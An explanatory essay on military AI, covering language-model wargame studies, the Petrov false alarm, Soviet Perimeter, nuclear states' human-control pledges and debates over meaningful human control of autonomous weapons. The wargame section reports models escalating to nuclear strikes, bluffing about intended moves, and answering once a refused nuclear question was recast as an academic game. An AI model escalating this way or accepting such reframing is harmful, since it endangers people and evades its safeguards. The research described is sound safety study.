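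Soldiers can also deter an attack because killing them would probably bring their country into the war. The RAND researchers concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, which suggests that an army could invite attack by replacing its soldiers with machines. But they also found that allies and rivals might not see the replacement as a weaker commitment. Losing a machine may provoke a government less than losing soldiers, but if a drone kills its people, it has as much reason for revenge as if a pilot had killed them.

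### How AI could calm a crisis

Wars can start because governments misjudge each other. If AI helped a government tell a military exercise from preparations for an invasion, the government would have less reason to assume the worst. CSIS argues that people who write about escalation often overlook this benefit. It also points out that wars are rare, so software trained on past events would normally treat extra surveillance flights as routine, not as the start of an attack. This would limit false alarms, but the software could also miss a real attack. Adjusting it to catch more attacks would produce more false alarms.

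Players in the CSIS games wanted more surveillance of the rival, but some worried that the rival's automated warning system might wrongly flag this as preparation for an attack. Players who had not been told about the rival's AI favoured more diplomatic contact and wanted each side to understand the other's systems.

An uncrewed weapon can also take risks that no commander would ask a crew to take. A frightened sailor may fire at an approaching boat because waiting could be fatal. A navy can program an uncrewed vessel to fire only after it has been hit, and if the vessel waits too long, the navy loses only the vessel. This would remove some of the pressure in Schelling's story, since the householder could let the burglar shoot first without risking his own life. But commanders would have to choose that setting and keep it during a crisis, and the players in RAND's game sometimes changed their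 settings to look tougher.

Good defences can also give leaders more time to decide. In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, President Biden urged Israel to "take the win", and Israel replied with a limited strike. Mass casualties would have made that restraint much harder. But the defences did not deter the attack, and Iran fired missiles at Israel again that October. Between nuclear powers, defences can also look like preparation for a first strike.

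### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2023 researchers have also been testing how AI itself behaves in a crisis, mostly using large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Officers may ask a chatbot for advice, as the use of Claude in Maven suggests, though nobody seriously proposes letting one command an army.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much-cited experiment. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and the researchers did not tell them that the world was simulated. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

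All five models escalated at first, and all of them built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. Nuclear attacks were rare except from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks, and the reason it generated for one was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat launched nuclear attacks in roughly 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

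A positive score on the researchers' measure of escalation doesn't mean that a model was mostly aggressive. They scored each peaceful step −2, each non-violent escalation 12, each violent one 28 and each nuclear one 60, so a country could take thirteen peaceful steps and one violent one and still score above zero. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to notice rare disasters. The models are also long out of date. The large gap between GPT-4 and its untrained version is probably the most lasting result, because it suggests that training can greatly reduce the danger.

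In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people in a war game. They divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams, and each team advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game.

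Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models behaved less like the experts. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on first, which is some evidence that machines can show restraint. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. Describing the simulated advisers as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so an army could learn very little from these models about how a particular group of officials would behave.

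The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could choose a different action from the one they had announced.

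At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession to the other side. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

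GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. An opponent that had learned to expect restraint could therefore be badly wrong. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that it would hold back. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

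He also built accidents into the simulation. Occasionally the computer replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such an accident, although it had already chosen a very dangerous action each time. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

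### What a game without real stakes can show

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results but did not get them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes how they put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players defused the dispute, and did so again after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They fought a nuclear war only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

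League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game matter more than the model's character. They admit that a few runs can't prove this, and their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. But other simulations also suggest that goals matter. In those described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, nuclear use was usually limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, so the models had little reason to settle for a draw.

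Another explanation is that models repeat what they have read. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, while much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts may learn the threats but not the doubts that governments keep private. League and Dawson saw a simpler kind of repetition in games about Napoleon, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

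Payne's 95 per cent is therefore the rate of nuclear use under one set of rules, not an estimate of how often AI would cause a nuclear war. A model has no cities or people to lose, and it may also answer differently when it treats the scenario as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, an August 2026 experiment with nine models, found that several refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

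People in wargames don't lose cities either, but they bring their experience and fears, and a game can change their minds. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American game from 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked the participants and helped move American policy away from the belief that a nuclear war could be controlled. Panda and Reddie think games between models offer nothing comparable, because those games provide information about models and not about the people who would fight a war.

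That information still matters if officials take a model's advice. Payne's games show that a model can be restrained in one setting and ruthless in another, so an army that tested it only in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it would behave in others. Passing more tests would not prove the model safe either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that there is no way to verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision in military use.

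Researchers could at least find out why the results differ so much. League and Dawson propose taking one model and one crisis, then changing only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

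## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments disagree about most limits on military AI, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these statements concern the final order to launch. AI is more likely to affect the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding whether to launch, and no state has explained in any detail how it will keep those under human control.

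### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when ordered and never otherwise, even if an enemy has destroyed the capital or a rogue officer tries to fire them. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because steps that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. Letting junior officers launch on their own authority makes retaliation more certain, but it also risks a launch that the country's leaders never wanted. Coded locks on the warheads stop a rogue officer from using them, but they also keep loyal officers from retaliating if everyone who knows the code is dead.

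Nuclear powers guard against unwanted launches by authenticating orders, limiting how many weapons any one post can fire, and sometimes requiring more than one person to agree. Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that leaders have good reason to adopt the first two safeguards, which protect their own control. They often resist needing someone else's agreement.

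Automation makes the dilemma sharper by removing human hesitation. That helps with "always", but it also removes a check against launching on a mistaken warning.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

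Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also distrusted machines in general. "We are wiser than the computers. We created them," he told Der Spiegel in a 2010 interview that Murray quotes in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*.

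The false alarm and its cause are well established. Petrov's reasoning is less certain, because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret and most of what we know about his thinking comes from interviews he gave many years later. The popular claim that he saved the world is the least certain. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that Soviet leaders could not have ordered a launch based on one warning system alone. Russia had an interest in saying so, but there were certainly other officers between Petrov and the leadership. He removed a serious risk of war, but nobody can say how large it was.

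### How often an alarm means an attack

Arithmetic also justified Petrov's scepticism. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given occasion is 1 in 10,000, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of occasions without one.

In a million such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. On the other 999,900 occasions it would give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would therefore be real, or about 9 per cent. The same calculation in symbols is known as Bayes' theorem:

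P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

An officer who knew only that the detector was "99 per cent accurate" could easily believe that an attack was almost certain, even though the odds were about ten to one against it.

A person can improve on those odds by using evidence that the detector ignores. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. With these made-up figures, the chance that Petrov faced a real attack falls from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

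Doubting an alarm is sometimes the wrong response. How likely an alarm is to be real depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, and better software would also make alarms more reliable.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after it, with 0.1% false alarms | Chance after it, with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

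The right-hand column gives a serious reason to use AI in early warning, since leaders would face fewer nights like Petrov's if AI cut false alarms to a tenth. But in the top row, an alarm would still be no more likely to be real than false. Engineers can count false alarms in quiet years, but they have no real nuclear attacks to test the detector on, and they can't know how it would behave in the confusion of a crisis. Nor can anyone say with confidence which row of the table applies on a particular night.

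AI could also make it harder for a person to apply their own judgment. Petrov could compare the report of five missiles with what he knew about American strategy. If software had combined the satellite data with radar and intelligence reports and shown him only an 87 per cent probability of attack, he would not have known whether the calculation accounted for the small number of missiles. He might also have had little time to ask. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, people now have less time to verify an alert and consult their superiors than at any point since the Cold War.

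### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s worried that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. According to David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, which Murray summarises, they considered a system in which a computer alone would order a nuclear counterattack. They eventually built Perimeter, which many people call the Dead Hand and which left the last step to a few duty officers deep underground.

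Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described in War on the Rocks how Perimeter reportedly works:

1. Someone in authority switches the system on, presumably during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
4. If no signal comes, it passes the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer.

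Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. It determined who could launch, and an officer still had to decide whether to do it. But he would probably have believed that his country's leaders were dead, and he would have had nobody to ask.

There is good evidence that Perimeter exists. Former Soviet officers have described it, and senior Russian officials said in 2011 that it still worked. The details are much less certain, because they come mainly from people who worked on the system and outsiders have not been able to check them. Accounts differ even on whether one officer or several would make the decision. Whether Russia has since added AI is unknown.

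Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, argued that a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that his forces would retaliate if the attack proved real. That would make it much easier to wait when an alarm had only a 9 per cent chance of being true. But the benefit depends on the sensors working and the officer in the bunker judging correctly, and submarines that can survive an attack also allow a leader to wait, without any automation.

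### What the nuclear powers have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, is the fullest list of states' promises of human control. Some states have promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others have also mentioned the steps that inform it.

| State | Main statements | Mentions the steps that inform the decision? |
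|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France (2022); promise of a human "in the loop" in all cases (2026) | Yes |
| Britain | Promise of human political control "at all times" (2022); the joint paper | Yes |
| France | The joint paper, which France cited again in 2026 | Yes |
| China | Statement with the United States (2024); white paper saying that people must take ultimate responsibility (2025) | No |
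| Russia | Report that human judgement plays "a decisive role" (2026) | No |
| India | Statement that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Support for human control over nuclear use; endorsement of a 2024 summit document with the joint paper's wording | Yes |

In a paper of August 2022, America, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration kept the words "informing and executing" in its May 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. American law is narrower. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decision, but that clause doesn't mention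 the information behind the decision.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. This was notable because China and the United States agree on so little about nuclear weapons. But the promise appears only in each government's account of the meeting, with no definitions and no means of verification. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November 2026 but published no nuclear agreement that would add these.

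Russia addressed the issue later and said less about it. In December 2024 it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it. Its 2026 statement describes what it says is its existing practice. Russia's Perimeter system could arguably fit that description, since an officer makes the final choice.

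The list includes nothing from Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, or from North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law may simply mean that officers have standing orders to fire, but it plainly puts making sure the weapons can be used ahead of preventing an accidental or unauthorized launch.

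None of these promises binds a government as a treaty would. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged the nuclear powers to publish policies ensuring that AI would never start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself, but its resolutions are not binding either. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but haven't formally renounced such a machine.

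### Warnings and advice before the decision

A president could make the final decision and still depend almost entirely on software. One program might classify some sensor signals as missiles and discard the rest. Another might combine those signals with intelligence reports and estimate that an attack is under way. A third might suggest three responses, and the president would have perhaps ten minutes to choose one. Governments that promised only that a person would make the decision would still have kept their promise. Even the broader Western promise might hold if an officer glanced at the estimate before passing it on.

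Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, argued in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that AI may do more harm by "shaping what commanders believe to be true" than by gaining authority over the weapons. He distinguishes nuclear command and control, the authority to direct the forces, from the hardware and software that carry information and orders. People can keep all of that authority while AI changes most of the software. His concern extends to conventional military systems, because how leaders understand a conventional war will affect how they interpret a nuclear warning.

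In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) says that the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy that hacked the conventional side might then seem to be attacking the nuclear side, and software set up for conventional operations could cause an accident with nuclear weapons. He quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. This shows that AI is close to nuclear planning, but not that it decides what counts as an attack.

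Peter W. Singer, who writes on the future of war, is less worried. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, he argues that militaries are spending heavily on AI, but not to use it in nuclear decisions. He cites a study which found that AI was unlikely to change nuclear command and control much, since these systems have had "automation but not autonomy" for decades. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will decide to launch nuclear weapons, but it does less to address Shanahan's concern, which extends to systems that no government would classify as nuclear.

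Others think AI advice could improve a president's decision. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president with only a few minutes to decide can't weigh many options today. Software might estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several alternatives, including more limited ones. It should be compared with a frightened person leafing through prepared plans, not with a team of advisers who have hours to think. The argument is strongest if the software can show that waiting is an option, and weaker if it makes a quick nuclear response look manageable. In a real crisis, nobody would have time to find out which effect it was having. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people would not reliably catch the software's mistakes.

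Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that governments should judge the risks of AI in the context of a country's wider nuclear posture. The same flawed warning system is much more dangerous in a country that plans to fire before enemy missiles land than in one that can wait for the explosions and still retaliate.

### Turning the promise into safeguards

In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) proposed that states use cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, had set out some possible safeguards in July. Kimball wants governments to:

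- keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from the systems that can launch weapons;
- build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems, so that no action leading to nuclear use or escalation can go ahead without human approval;
- stop using AI-assisted software to pick targets for nuclear war plans, or to pick new ones once a nuclear war has begun.

Kimball called in September for independent audits, in addition to the regular reports on nuclear AI that he wants armies to make. Physical disconnection is the clearest of these proposals, because an engineer can check whether a cable or radio link exists far more easily than whether a program is reliable. But it would not have helped Petrov, who was himself the link between the warning and the leadership, because a person can pass on a false alarm even when the computers are disconnected.

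Giving that person more time would help more. The Rome Declaration, an appeal that Nobel laureates and other experts issued in July 2026, calls for longer decision times as well as human control, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, in which a government searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could go wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that take account of AI.

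Another proposal, in War on the Rocks, is a numerical ceiling on the chance of an accidental launch. This would require engineers to say how safe they think a system is. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year adds up to about 0.5 per cent over 50 years, and about 4 per cent if nine countries each ran that risk independently. It would also be very hard to show that a complicated AI system met the ceiling, for the same reason that its detection rate is hard to test.

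Unlike limits on the number of weapons, most of these measures make a country safer even if its rivals do nothing. They make its own arsenal less likely to fire by mistake, so it can adopt them without waiting for its rivals or inspecting their bunkers. The main exception to this shared interest in preventing accidents would be a government that wanted its rivals to think it might lose control. Researchers at Perry World House also argue that armies absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. They think the usual complaint that AI changes too fast for diplomacy is overstated.

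### Automation as a way to make threats

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz think a government could have that motive. Nuclear blackmail is hard because a threat to attack another nuclear power is a threat to commit suicide, and the other side may not believe it. A leader can make the threat more believable by giving up some control. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) argues that an automatic launch system would also make a nuclear threat more believable, because a computer would carry it out even if doing so were suicidal.

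Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments, described in *Delegating Destruction*. People in Britain read about an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps the decision for himself. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed his orders.

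| Study | Participants | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Each person read one version |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | The same, but without the statement that a computer would make the final decision |
| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | Each MP read both versions, in random order |

In the first study, people who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20 per cent against 10.9 per cent). MPs were 9 percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automatic, or about ten or eleven of the 117.

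The results did not fully match the theory. MPs did not, on average, find the automatic threat more believable, although the theory was that people would back down because it was more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. In the first study, the automatic threat also did not increase support for military spending, although the researchers had expected it to. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the participants still supported using force against the Russians, whichever version they read.

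A bigger difficulty is that the participants knew the system was real. In an actual crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO of this, and it would be very unlikely to share the source code. It would also have a strong reason to bluff, because a fake doomsday machine offers the same advantage as a real one without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this but reply that a threat may work even if the other side thinks it only might be true. They add that a leader who was losing a war might seem desperate enough to set up a real one.

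Singer's point that authoritarian rulers are especially reluctant to hand important decisions to anyone else weighs against the theory. China, for example, reserves nuclear launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. The Soviet record also weighs against the theory. Moscow built a nearly automatic system but kept it secret from Washington, so it could not have been using the system to make threats.

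The machine would also endanger the country that built it. If each day of a crisis brought a 1 per cent chance that it would mistake an innocent flight for an attack and launch, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a month would be about 26 per cent. Some leaders might accept that risk briefly to win a war, but most would surely prefer to bluff.

Two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have nevertheless argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own to deter a surprise attack. Schwartz and Horowitz think NATO countries should refuse to build one. They would rather strengthen the forces that can survive a first strike, so that governments have less reason to automate retaliation. They would also threaten sanctions against any country caught building such a system, and they want the nuclear powers to sign a binding ban on automatic launch and write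 it into their own laws. They admit that verifying the ban might be impossible, but a leader who had signed it could not boast of an automatic system without admitting a breach.

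## What meaningful human control means

The nuclear powers can promise human control in one sentence because they are mostly talking about one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Armies use conventional weapons thousands of times a day, so people who want human control over those weapons have to explain what it consists of. They usually call it "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" matters because every weapon is under some human control, even if a person only switches it on.

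### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36. In March 2013 a minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal if the software assessed the law properly. Both statements could be true if "control" just meant that somebody had set up the mission. The group therefore asked Britain to promise "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and argued that setting a weapon's parameters did not count as such control.

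Article 36 (2016) later gave two premises for the idea: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding why, is not really in control.

The words "individual attacks" come from international humanitarian law, which places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They have to check that the target is military, weigh the likely harm to civilians and call the attack off if the facts change. One attack can involve several explosions and several targets, but it needs some limits in space and time. Otherwise a general could approve a month of fighting as a single "attack", and nobody would have to weigh the danger to civilians in each village. The group fears that autonomous weapons will lead to the word being used this broadly.

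### The elements of control

A drone that recognises and attacks tanks can illustrate what campaigners usually ask for:

- **Technology that users can predict and understand.** A commander need not read the drone's code, but should know what sets it off and what it might mistake for a tank. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) calls this a "functional understanding".
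- **Adequate information.** The commander needs to know what the attack is for, how powerful the drone's warhead is, and who and what else is nearby.
- **Timely judgement and a chance to intervene.** Someone decides to launch on the basis of fresh information, and can stop the drone if it will be flying for long.
- **Limits on targets, area and duration.** The drone attacks only certain kinds of object, in a certain place, for a certain time.
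- **Accountability.** The commander answers for the attack, and the people who built the drone and supplied the intelligence answer for their part.

Limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose that every 50 square kilometres of a district contains one civilian vehicle that the drone would mistake for a tank, and that another arrives each hour. If the drone searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours, the number of such vehicles it could come across is, on average:

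(A / 50) × (1 + T)

In a hypothetical example, a drone that searches 2 square kilometres for ten minutes has about a 1 in 20 chance of sharing the area with an object it might attack. With the same software and operator, a drone that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours could come across 56 such objects, so the operator can predict far less about what it will hit. The location also matters, because a commander may know more about a large stretch of open sea than about a few city streets.

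### Tracking and tracing

The list of elements does not explain how they combine to give humans control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, looks for an answer in the literature on free will. According to one influential theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turns this theory into two conditions for machines.

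The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. If children in the target area would be a reason for the commander to hold fire, the attack has to stop when children appear, whether the software or a person stops it. Good test results do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that had learned to look for churned mud might find every tank on a wet training ground and then attack a tractor.

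The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be able to intervene at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped after launch.

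Under these conditions, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful human control over it. The attack would be a deliberate crime for which the commander is clearly responsible. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't guarantee that a weapon is used well. Control can also fail when everyone means well. The programmers may know the software's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the software. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, and better training might do more to fix this than better software.

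Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the tracking condition leaves much open to dispute. It refers to the "relevant" reasons, and people who disagree about how much danger to civilians is acceptable will also disagree about whether a weapon tracks those reasons.

### The American formula

The Pentagon uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgment once, before launch, whereas "control" suggests some power over what happens after launch. In War on the Rocks, one of the people who updated the directive called it a myth that the policy bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop for each use of force. The American government has also declined to say what level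 is appropriate. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it called "appropriate" "a flexible term" with no fixed level that suits every case.

The directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else to break off or ask an operator for further input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before the Pentagon fields them.

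### The formula in the UN draft

Diplomats at the CCW have combined the two ideas. Their expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The 18 December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments had agreed to this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was final until they had agreed on everything.

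The draft covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in to do any of those tasks. Such a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets in advance. Without that clarification, the draft would cover almost nothing, since people always tell a weapon roughly what to look for. A weapon that only injures people or destroys objects also counts, despite the word "lethal" in the name.

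Human Rights Watch worries that governments could use the word "identify" to narrow the scope. A government might argue, for instance, that a missile that attacks anything with a certain heat pattern selects its targets but doesn't identify them. Negotiators had dropped the word. When they brought it back, they added the clarification about parameters to reassure critics, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Some of the critics still thought the clarification was inadequate.

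The draft is more specific than the American directive about what control involves. States should:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning as it goes;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
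- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

However, the draft uses the word "should", and Human Rights Watch points out that it contains no explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack human control. The closest provision bans using autonomous weapons if the user can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, commented on a later draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published that August. It called the characterisation essential and asked governments not to narrow it. By then the draft again required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a requirement Human Rights Watch had found missing from the December version. But negotiators had removed the restriction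 to military objects, and they weakened other wording in September.

The ICRC wants to restore that restriction in a precise form, by allowing autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, and the passengers may have changed by the time a weapon arrives. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

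### One drone under three formulas

The differences are easier to see in an example where a commander gives the same tank-hunting drone three different orders. In the third case, the drone's software can also recognise people.

| Order | American directive | CCW draft of December 2025 | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a tank column seen ten minutes ago in an empty field of 2 square kilometres | Allowed, once senior officials have approved the drone | Allowed | Probably allowed, as a single attack |
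| Search 400 square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank | Possibly allowed, if tests show that the drone keeps to those limits | Doubtful, because the effects are hard to anticipate | Not allowed, unless a person assesses each new attack |
| Search the field and attack armed people | Possibly allowed, with senior approval | Contrary to the advice to attack only military objects | Not allowed |

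These answers are partly guesswork, because none of the three formulas contains a number. All three would probably allow the first order, so the words "judgment" and "control" matter less for a short attack on a known target than the debate over them implies. They matter much more in the second case, where the American formula lets a commander decide in advance that six hours and 400 square kilometres are acceptable, while Article 36 wants a person to look at the circumstances again before each attack.

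### Mines and ship guns

An anti-personnel mine is one of the simplest weapons, but Article 36 thinks it meets the usual description of an autonomous weapon. Once a soldier has armed it, it explodes without further human action. The soldier may understand it perfectly and accept responsibility for it, so it can meet the tracing condition. It clearly fails the tracking condition, because a pressure plate responds to weight and not to whether the person on it is a soldier, a farmer or a child. The mine covers a tiny area, but it may stay live for decades, long after the reason for laying it has gone.

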